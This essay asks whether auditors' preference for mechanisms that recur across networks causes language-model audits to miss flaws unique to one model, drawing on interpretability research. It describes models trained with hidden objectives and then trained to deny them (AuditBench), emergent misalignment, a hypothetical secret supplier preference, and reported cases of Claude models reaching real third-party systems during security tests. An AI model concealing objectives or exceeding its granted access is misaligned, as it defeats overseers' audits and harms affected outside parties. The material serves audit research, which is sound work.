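# Does favouring mechanisms that recur across neural networks make model audits miss rare ones?

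## Model audits and the idea of recurrence across networks

A model audit systematically checks a trained AI system for behaviour its developers did not intend or do not know about. Most audits examine language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, because they can answer ordinary questions well and still have a tendency that appears only in some conversations. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their own goals, describes the auditor's task as finding out whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing hidden objectives.

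In one harmless case, OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that crept in subtly, with no failed test to point to its source. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a training signal meant to mark good answers for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional style of reply, had accidentally favoured creatures. No auditor had seen this fault before. An outside auditor who didn't know how OpenAI trained the models could also have explained the habit by a mechanism familiar from many models, which pick up stock imagery from the text they learn from. That explanation would have fitted too, because playful writing has plenty of goblins in it.

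In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) start with examples such as a model that refuses requests unevenly across groups of people or inserts a planted talking point into its answers. The auditor has to decide whether the cause is generic, shared across a family of models, or specific to the model being audited, and each diagnosis calls for a different fix. Repeating the last stage of training may remove a quirk that comes from one faulty reward, but it probably won't remove one that comes from text every developer uses.

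An auditor who has seen a mechanism in twenty other networks has good reason to look for it in the next one, but favouring such mechanisms could make auditors miss those that exist in only one model. No published experiment appears to have compared auditors with and without this preference, so the evidence has to come from related work.

### How a network comes to have mechanisms nobody designed

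Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they start with random weights (the numbers that determine the network's output) and adjust them until the network predicts the next word well across a very large amount of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or with a reward signal like the one that led to the goblins.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with relatively little compute by freezing the existing weights and learning a small add-on. A layer that multiplied its input by a matrix *W* now multiplies it by *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 32 holds about 262,000, which is enough to give a model a new and lasting tendency.

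Every training run also has a seed, a random number that fixes the starting weights and often the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in seed usually produce models that perform about equally well, though the models may differ internally.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out those mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. A preference for familiar mechanisms affects which hypotheses the auditor forms, and it can also influence how the auditor chooses the parts.

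Researchers mostly study features rather than individual neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. At each layer, a network represents each word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for something, such as a topic or a word pattern. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require a feature to have a causal role, meaning that changing its strength should change the associated behaviour.

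The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to approximate another network's internal activity using a few features from a large dictionary. It represents the activity *h* at one point as *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* is the dictionary and *z* is a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. Minimising this formula does not guarantee that the resulting dictionary is the one the network uses.

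A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a network should predict C. An early attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, records at each position which item came just before. A later head, called the induction head, attends to the position that follows the earlier B, which contains C, and raises the probability of C.

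Researchers test such claims by intervening on the network. In ablation, they switch a component off, or replace its activity with a reference value, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. If most of it does, the component was necessary. They can also replace everything except the component to test whether it is sufficient. In steering, they add a multiple of a feature's direction to the network's activity and check whether the output changes as predicted.

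### Hidden objectives and models with planted flaws

A hidden objective is a goal or tendency that a model acquired in training and does not disclose when asked. To test whether auditing methods can detect one, researchers deliberately train models to have known flaws. These are called model organisms, by analogy with laboratory mice.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of models among the studies considered here. The researchers made 56 models from one Llama model with 70 billion weights, using LoRA add-ons, and gave each model one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned from chats that display the behaviour, others from documents that describe it. At first many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers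 trained them further not to admit it. The auditor is an investigator agent, a language model given a set of tools and told to find out what is wrong with another model.

### When several explanations pass

Several incompatible explanations of one network can pass every test that the auditor has tried. This problem is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports it in very small networks trained on logic functions. Under the paper's definition, two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An explanation of the goblins in terms of rewards does not conflict with one in terms of features, so both can be true.

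Exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is a simple example of real conflict. A network might compute it as "at least one, and not both", or as "the left without the right, or the right without the left". Both methods give the same output on all four possible inputs, so behaviour alone cannot show which one the network uses. An auditor has to look inside the network, and what they find there may also fit both descriptions.

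Something else then has to break the tie, and an obvious candidate is track record. Three definitions help here:

- A **recurrence prior** is a preference, before looking closely at a model, for explanations already found in other networks.
- An **idiosyncratic mechanism** is one that is present in the audited model and absent from most comparable ones, because of the model's seed or its particular fine-tuning.
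- **Direct evidence** consists of observations and interventions on the audited model itself, such as switching off a component and measuring the change in behaviour.

When direct evidence favours neither explanation, the prior alone determines the verdict, so its quality matters most in those cases. The result also depends heavily on which models count as "comparable". The goblin habit persisted across several generations of OpenAI's models, so it was common within that family. It would probably count as idiosyncratic if the comparison were with other developers' models, which were not trained with the faulty reward.

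### Four things called recurrence

Researchers use "recurrence", and related words such as "universality", for findings that have little to do with one another. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, criticises most of the literature for treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. At least four kinds of finding need to be separated, because researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

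Some studies test recurrence by keeping the network the same and retraining only the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features, with a new random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this on part of Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of about 131,000 features and found that different seeds shared only 30% of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They counted a feature as returning if another dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Many features returned in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, and the average return rate was about 75%. The two percentages do not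 contradict each other, because the studies used different networks and dictionary sizes. Since neither study changed the network between runs, a feature that fails to return is evidence about the autoencoder and cannot by itself show that one network has a mechanism another lacks.

To test for recurrence across seeds, researchers retrain the whole network with the same design and data but a different random seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models up to 50 times each and matched every attention head to the most similar head in the same layer of the other copies, judging similarity by which words the heads attend to. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity between matched heads was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*,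 Trott (2025) studied a simpler case, heads that attend to the immediately preceding word, in nine seeds at each of four sizes of the open Pythia models. This attention consistently became strong at around 1,000 training steps across seeds, but the heads' positions in the network varied considerably more.

*Test, then Route* (2026) examines how models follow a conditional rule given in the prompt, and finds a distinct stage that tests the condition in two of Google's Gemma models and in Alibaba's Qwen model. In both Gemma models, this stage is a little past the middle of the network. The stages are closer together in the smaller Gemma model, where they all fall within two layers of each other, than in Qwen, where processing of the condition peaks at layer 23 and the answer begins to form at layer 30. *What, Where, and How* reports a larger difference in position. The layers that handle code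 structure come early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model, so an auditor who expected to find them in the same place would search the wrong layers.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. They fine-tuned separate copies of one Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the original model's activity towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. But these models share their pretrained weights, so "head 4 of layer 21" refers to the same pretrained component in each. In networks trained from different seeds, the numbering of heads within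 a layer is arbitrary, as Trott notes. The overlap shows where three kinds of harmful data acted on one starting model, but does not show whether they would act on similar components in a Gemma model.

It is easy to draw bad inferences by moving from one of these findings to another. Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure does not mean that the other 70% of features are peculiar to Llama. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, but this does not show that a hidden objective from the next fine-tuning run will resemble one from the last, since induction heads help predict text in general and a secret loyalty does not.

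Whether a mechanism recurs also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that networks trained from two different seeds can learn features that point in different directions but match once one network's activity is rotated onto the other's. Trott distinguishes several ways in which two circuits can correspond: what they do, where they sit, when they form in training, how they connect to other components, and what geometric shape they take. The heads he studied match closely in when they form but only loosely in where they sit. A claim that a mechanism recurs is therefore not very informative unless it specifies in what respect and across which networks.

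### Two questions for an auditor

Trott also borrows a distinction from the human sciences between research that seeks general claims about many cases and research that describes a single case. He places most mechanistic interpretability in the first group. An audit belongs in the second, because someone has to decide what to do about the particular model being audited.

An auditor checking whether a model contains a familiar mechanism knows roughly what to look for, can ablate it, and can compare the result with earlier cases. Checking whether the model contains anything else is a different kind of work, because the auditor has no candidate to test. To conclude that nothing else is present, the auditor must have searched whatever the known mechanisms fail to explain.

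Confirming that a model uses a familiar mechanism does not show whether it also uses others. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway without finding the others that contribute to the same behaviour, and they say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. For example, The Decoder reports that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to other modes. An auditor who traced the habit only to that personality would have correctly identified one source but left a third of the goblin mentions unexplained.

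A recurrence prior helps auditors find familiar mechanisms, but there are three views on how it affects the search for anything else. The first is that auditors should favour recurring mechanisms, because an explanation that has held up in many networks is less likely to be an accident of one analysis. The second is that they should distrust recurrence, because a hidden objective can come from a single model's own training, and a search that ranks explanations by familiarity will reach such an objective last. The third, which Wu and Che have built into a working method, is that auditors should subtract recurring mechanisms as a baseline and study what is left.

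## The case for favouring explanations that recur

The idea that mechanisms recur across neural networks predates the auditing of language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that analogous features and circuits form across image-recognition models and tasks, which researchers call the universality hypothesis. They had seen a few simple features, such as neurons that detect curves, in several networks of different design and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects, but they called this evidence "anecdotal". They also pointed out that neurons in two networks can respond to nearly the same pictures while detecting different things, such as fur in one and dogs' bodies in the other.

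Olah and colleagues compared circuits with cells to explain why universality matters. Species share most of their cellular machinery, and biologists might not study cells in general if every species had its own. If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new network. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues thought circuit research could survive that outcome, but an auditor would have to start from nothing with every model.

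A lack of shared mechanisms could also make each audit harder. If small networks can learn the same task through circuits with nothing in common, then one large language model may contain many separate circuits for a single task, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) points out. Earlier work seemed to show that networks learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) through such unrelated circuits. But the paper reports that the networks' internal representations have equivalent geometry, which makes universality plausible again for that task.

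In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. According to Barez and colleagues, detailed findings should transfer readily between models if the strong form is true, but if only the weak form is true, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others. Under the weak form, an auditor would still know what kind of algorithm to expect, but not which components to examine.

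### One network, many explanations

A recurrence prior is useful to auditors only when tests on a single network fail to single out one explanation. The best evidence that this happens comes from Méloux and colleagues, who trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. They chose such a small network so that they could list every candidate explanation instead of sampling them.

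They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible sub-network on its own, kept those that computed exclusive-or without error, and looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate formulas for exclusive-or and looked for groups of neurons that behave like the formulas' intermediate steps. They tested these groups with interchange interventions, replacing some of the network's activity with activity from a run on a different input and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found multiple explanations at all four levels.

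| Question about the network | Answers that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Which part of it does the work? | 85 circuits |
| What does a given circuit compute? | about 536 readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | both of the candidates tried |
| Where in the network does the algorithm sit? | 159 placements, across the two candidates |

Méloux and colleagues found more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, most of them incompatible with one another. When they repeated the analysis with other seeds and network sizes, no network had exactly one circuit explanation, and widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

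We don't know whether language models are this ambiguous. They may be less so, because networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates, and language models perform many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size, which seems right given how fast the number of valid explanations grew.

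An auditor could break the tie by choosing the simplest explanation. In these experiments, simplicity did not narrow the choice to one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question why an explanation should be rejected in favour of an entirely different one just because it involves one more neuron. Recurrence looks like a better tie-breaker than simplicity, which is only a preference, because it adds new observations from other networks.

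Some claims about a single network can be settled without a tie-breaker. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 223 claims about circuits in seven language models and certified 220 of them by intervening on each model alone. The number of interventions needed depends on *D*\*, the average information that one well-chosen intervention gives for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. Certifying a claim with an error rate of at most α takes at least log(1/α)/*D*\* interventions on average, which is about 300 when α = 0.05 and *D*\* = 0.01. If *D*\* is zero, no number of interventions is enough, and the experimenter needs a different kind of access to the network.

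These results are compatible with the 45,000 explanations because the certified claims are narrower. A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads is enough to carry the answer to a question. Several different sets could be enough, and the claim does not specify what the heads compute. So direct evidence can establish a good deal about one model without showing which algorithm it runs. The case for favouring recurrence is strongest for questions that direct evidence leaves unanswered, including any that would take more interventions than the auditor can run.

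### How much depends on the analyst

Explanations also vary with the choices of the person looking for them. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured by how much, using GPT-2 and a standard exercise. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Anyone searching for the circuit behind this ability has to make several technical decisions, and Mahale varied seven:

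- the objective used to score the model's internal connections
- what to put in place of a connection when switching it off
- which altered prompts supply that replacement
- how to measure the circuit's success
- where to set the cut-off for including a connection
- how to word the prompts
- which sample of prompts to use.

Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit.

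Mahale wanted to know what happens when a company files such a circuit with a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include "the general logic of the AI system" in their documentation. Mahale therefore used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components take part. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, located the behaviour in a large set of components in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, located it in a few components in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

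Two competent analysts using defensible methods could therefore file contradictory accounts of the same model. Mahale proposes that a statement should be considered fit to file only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it, and the loosest threshold considered is 80%. A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which analysis is correct. None of the statements about GPT-2 would pass, not even the vaguest one, which was meant for the public.

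The 73.2% figure probably overstates the problem. Much of the disagreement is about circuit size, which depends on the cut-off rule. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, the rate fell to 27.1%. Many of the conflicting circuits are also poor explanations. A third of them had only ten connections, and circuits that small gave the right answer about half the time. An auditor would presumably discard those before interpreting them. Mahale also tested only one model on one task. Still, contradictory answers in a quarter of comparisons would be a serious weakness in a document that a regulator relies on.

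This supports favouring explanations that recur when an analysis is repeated, though the repetition does not have to involve other networks. Mahale used the same network throughout. An auditor worried about the effect of a particular cut-off can rerun the analysis on the same model with a different cut-off, which gives direct evidence about that model. Other networks become useful when the reruns keep giving different results, or when every available method might share a flaw.

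### Two accounts of the same arithmetic

In a dispute about small networks, two credible explanations conflict and both recur. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing one reordering after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this group multiplication. The network receives two reorderings, *a* and *b*, and has to output the result, *ab*.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks solve this with matrices. In their account, the network represents each reordering *a* as a matrix ρ(*a*), so that multiplying the matrices for two reorderings gives the matrix for their combination, ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). For each possible answer *c*, it then computes the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when *abc*⁻¹ changes nothing, which happens when *c* = *ab*. They reported this algorithm in every network they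 examined, covering seven groups, two network designs and four seeds of each. Several families of matrices would work, and across 50 further seeds the networks differed in which families they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues took this as support for weak universality and evidence against the strong form.

Stander, Yu and colleagues copied the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), training 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six, but came to a different conclusion. In their account, neurons sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put a given object in a given place. A neuron receives one number for *a* and another for *b*, and the two cancel out when the combined reordering belongs to the neuron's set. With five objects and five places there are 25 such sets, and knowing which ones contain the answer is enough to identify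 it. Stander and colleagues tested the cancellation by reversing the signs of these numbers. As their account predicts, accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the numbers for one input and stayed at 100% when they reversed both. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, and they argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits theirs equally well.

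Favouring explanations that recur would not have helped here. Each team had supported its account with evidence from dozens of networks and with ablations. Counting networks can distinguish between two explanations only if one recurs less often than the other, and rival explanations of the same structure will tend to recur together.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined the networks more closely in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer. In their account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, and a neuron built this way must have both of the properties described earlier.

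Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test. If an explanation is right and reasonably complete, a computer should be able to use it to prove that the network is accurate faster than by trying every input. They wrote such proofs for 100 networks trained on five objects. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. A failed proof does not refute an explanation, since the proof itself may be clumsy. But when they inspected the failures, they found 45 networks that did depart from their account, some by leaving out part of the sum it requires.

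All 100 networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the same design and the same task, and all had the two properties that the earlier teams had reported and found persuasive. But the fuller mechanism described only about half of the networks. An auditor who knew the literature and received one of the other 45 would have recognised the two properties and probably given the wrong explanation. Interventions might not have caught the mistake either. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that cannot be using the coset method as described, the results pointed the same way as before.

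*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with this dispute. Both original papers had passed peer review, but a third was needed to show that each was partly right and that their methods made them hard to compare. Lan and colleagues conclude that the field needs a permanent system for checking its claims, including a place for replications and negative results that would not make a paper on their own. This system would also rely on repetition, but by different analysts as well as on different networks.

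### What repetition rules out

Chance, an unlucky choice of prompts or a habit of seeing patterns in noise can mislead an analyst, but such mistakes seldom repeat. Suppose a false explanation has a one-in-five chance of looking right in any one analysis. If the errors are independent, its chance of looking right in five networks is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. This is the best argument for a recurrence prior, and it explains why Bali and colleagues say that a circuit should not count as definitive until researchers have found it consistently across random initialisations.

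Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for the same standard and give examples on both sides. Researchers once had high hopes for neurons that respond to a single class of image, because they are easy to interpret. Later work showed that these neurons harm a network's performance and are left over from early training, so they are a poor basis for explaining a finished network. By contrast, researchers have watched induction heads form during training in many models and have linked them to the models' growing ability to learn from examples in a prompt, although later studies complicated that link. Biderman and colleagues also think that recurrence helps analysts describe mechanisms at the right level. If the neurons that take part in a circuit change from one model to the next, then "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes a chance result of one training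 run.

The most regular result of this kind comes from Trott's study of heads that attend to the preceding word. He gave each head a score,

*R* = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*,

where *n* is the number of words or word pieces in a sentence and *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from item *i* to the one before. A head that always looks exactly one step back scores 1. Trott took the highest score in each of his 36 Pythia models at 16 points in training. A single curve, with training time as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation in those scores (*R*² = 0.95), even though the largest models had about 30 times as many weights as the smallest. Two seeds of the same size followed almost identical paths, with an average correlation of 0.99.

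It is hard to see how chance or an analyst's whim could produce that pattern. It also makes sense that the pattern recurs, because knowing the previous word helps to predict the next one, so every language model can benefit from such a head. As Trott acknowledges, however, he measured where the heads direct their attention and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

The one-in-3,000 calculation assumes that the five results are independent. If a flaw in a shared tool produces the false explanation, it will do so in every network, and the chance of being fooled five times stays at one in five. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders yield plausible-looking features even in untrained networks with random weights, as do saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to the output. A pattern that appears in untrained networks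 would appear in trained ones too, and could look universal when it comes from the tool. Auditors can guard against this by running the same tool on an untrained network, and by checking that an explanation holds up under a different method as well as in a different network.

### From many networks to one

If a mechanism appears in many trained networks when studied with several methods, and does not appear in untrained ones, then networks almost certainly do learn it. This evidence does not show whether the network under audit uses it.

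If a mechanism has appeared in *k* of *n* networks, and nothing else is known, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it will appear in the next one at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a mechanism found in nine out of nine networks, that is 10/11, or about 91%. The rule assumes that the next network is like another draw from the same pool. That assumption is fair for a tenth seed of a Pythia model, so an auditor of that model should take Trott's result into account. For a model that a company has fine-tuned on its own data, the assumption is still reasonable for mechanisms that come from pretraining, such as previous-token heads. It is much weaker for mechanisms that fine-tuning added, because the other networks never saw that data.

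Even within one pool of networks, the most common answer can often be wrong. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 did so perfectly. The smallest set of neurons that carried the answer had three neurons in 19 networks, two neurons in ten networks, and four neurons in one network. An auditor who assumed three every time would be wrong about 11 of the 30, and the networks' behaviour on the task would not reveal the errors. The auditor could avoid them by measuring each network directly.

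It also matters which property recurs. Someone auditing a finished model usually has no record of its training, so knowing that previous-token heads form at a regular time is little help. Knowing which layer they form in would be more useful, but in the smallest Pythia models this was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. That still gives the auditor a short list of layers to check first, though the auditor still has to check them.

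Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise to average away, but an auditor may need to find one of those details.

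## The case that favouring recurrence hides what an audit looks for

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on its own customer chats, and something in them gives the model a lasting preference for one supplier. No other network was trained on those chats, so an auditor could study a thousand other models without finding this preference. The case against a recurrence prior starts from this mismatch between the models auditors learn from and the model they have to judge. It is a version of the reference-class problem in statistics, where the probability of an event depends on which group of past cases it is compared with.

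Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. An auditor has to find out whether one particular model has a flaw that its developers do not know about.
2. Some flaws have a cause that only this model's training contained, such as a faulty reward, a fine-tuning dataset or an unlucky seed.
3. The catalogue of known mechanisms comes from other models, whose training did not contain that cause, so the mechanism behind the flaw is not in the catalogue.
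4. An auditor with a recurrence prior looks for catalogued mechanisms first and has limited time.
5. A catalogued mechanism often fits the behaviour well enough to pass, even when it is not the cause or not the whole cause.

If all five hold, a recurrence prior makes the auditor more likely to miss flaws of this kind, however large the catalogue becomes.

Premise 1 states what an audit is for. The other four are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of valid explanations in tiny networks, which supports premise 5 at least for networks of that size. Nobody has tested premise 4 directly, although audits of models with planted behaviours give some indirect evidence. Premise 3 can fail if training on different data still produces the same mechanism, or if researchers add models with planted flaws to the catalogue, which would then cover flaws of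 those kinds.

On premise 2, networks certainly differ in ways that nobody would expect from studying their close relatives. He et al. looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer when a model has to name Mary as the person who receives John's drink. They studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, which share one training recipe and differ only in seed. In each of the five, exactly one pair of heads was enough. By Laplace's rule, an auditor who had seen only those five would put the chance that some pair is enough in GPT-2 small at 6/7, or about 86%. But no pair among its 144 heads was enough, and the smallest sufficient set had three, though all six models were at least 98.9% accurate. With a stricter threshold for "enough", the size of the smallest set varied even among the models that differed only in seed, and in one model it went from two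 to three and back during the second half of training. However, none of these differences is a flaw, let alone one as serious as a secret loyalty.

A growing catalogue can make the problem worse. If a mechanism has appeared in none of *n* networks, Laplace's rule gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of appearing in the next one, which is 1% after 98 networks and 0.1% after 998. The auditor becomes more confident with each network that the next one lacks the mechanism. But if none of the networks studied had the faulty reward or the odd dataset, they provide no information about its effects. Models trained on the same data would be a better comparison, but there may not be any for a fine-tune that a company made only once.

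### How the preference can cause a miss

If an auditor takes the list of things to test from earlier audits, a new kind of flaw will not be on it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident because staff were wrong about where to look. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real third-party systems during security tests. Staff had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they believed the model could have reached the internet. They had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August they found a fourth incident there. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Recurrence across networks played no part in this mistake, but an auditor who searches only where earlier models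 went wrong runs the same risk, and can't always widen the search this much afterwards.

A familiar explanation can also end the search too early. Suppose a model praises weak business plans. Flattery is a well-known fault in chat models, so the auditor finds a flattery feature, switches it off and sees most of the praise disappear. The auditor reports flattery and stops there. But the remaining praise goes only to plans that use one particular supplier, which fine-tuning taught the model to favour. The report is accurate but misses this more important flaw, which remains in the model. The auditor would probably have asked more about the remaining praise if an unfamiliar explanation had accounted for the same share.

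Finally, an auditor who finds something unfamiliar may discard it as noise. The temptation is strong with sparse autoencoders, because many of their features don't reappear when the autoencoder is trained again with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose found this in three language models, and the problem was worse with TopK autoencoders, a leading design that allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. In their Llama example, an auditor who kept only the features that reappeared would discard about 92,000 of 131,000.

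Gerasimov and colleagues give a reason not to discard features that fail to recur across runs. These features have weak effects individually, but together they occupy a small region of the network's activity space that does recur. Each autoencoder divides this region differently, so an auditor who discarded the features would lose a real part of the network's activity. Neither study shows whether idiosyncratic mechanisms tend to occur in such regions. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once, raise a related worry because their training favours features that both models share.

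### A habit from one reward signal

The overuse of "goblin" by OpenAI's models is the best-documented example of a habit with a local cause. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for specific verbal tics. They included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses and asked them to check those words. A list of tics already known from other models would probably have left both out. The check showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time, perhaps because the words were still rare.

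With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. One generic explanation was that the model had picked up a broad internet trend. OpenAI rejected it because a trend should have spread more evenly, whereas "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions, and the ratio of the two rates is

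(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78.

Goblins appeared about 78 times as often per response under the "Nerdy" personality as elsewhere. If the trend had been spread evenly, the ratio would have been close to 1.

That ratio rules out the internet trend but not another familiar explanation, the system prompt. This is a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation, and the one used for this personality told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Models generally follow such instructions, and playful writing tends to mention goblins. An auditor could reasonably have stopped investigating there, and OpenAI agrees that the prompt was part of the explanation.

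Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from the same training task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by creature words would have done so in roughly half. Staff also found that as the habit grew during training under the "Nerdy" prompt, it grew by nearly the same proportion without it, and the prompt cannot explain the rise in replies written without it. Together these findings make a good case that the reward caused the habit, but OpenAI could reach them only because it had the reward signals and the outputs from training, and an outside auditor may have neither.

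OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned these creatures, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured playful outputs, some of those outputs contained creatures, the model produced them more often, and developers reused its outputs as fine-tuning examples.

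The habit appeared in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the three models had a common source, so they count for little more than one observation. When developers pass training data from one model to the next, recurrence within a product line is not independent confirmation. Someone who only counted models might have concluded that the habit was a general property of language models.

Models from different companies can also agree because of a common source. Dellinger (2026), in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?*, reports on a Cornell University study of about 20,000 short stories by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Words from a list of eleven, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and the name "Elias", appeared in 88% of the stories. The study suggests that guardrails added in safety training may be responsible. If so, the models resemble one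 another because their developers trained them in similar ways, and a fourth company's model, trained differently, might not show the effect.

The goblin case supports premise 2, since one reward gave a family of models a habit that nobody would have thought to catalogue. It is much weaker evidence about hidden objectives, because the habit was harmless and visible, users and employees kept reporting it, and OpenAI found it by counting words in the models' outputs. A model with a secret loyalty might produce no odd word to count. There is also no sign that favouring familiar mechanisms slowed OpenAI's search for the cause. The effect looked small, and staff returned to it when it grew.

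### Research on universals and research on incidents

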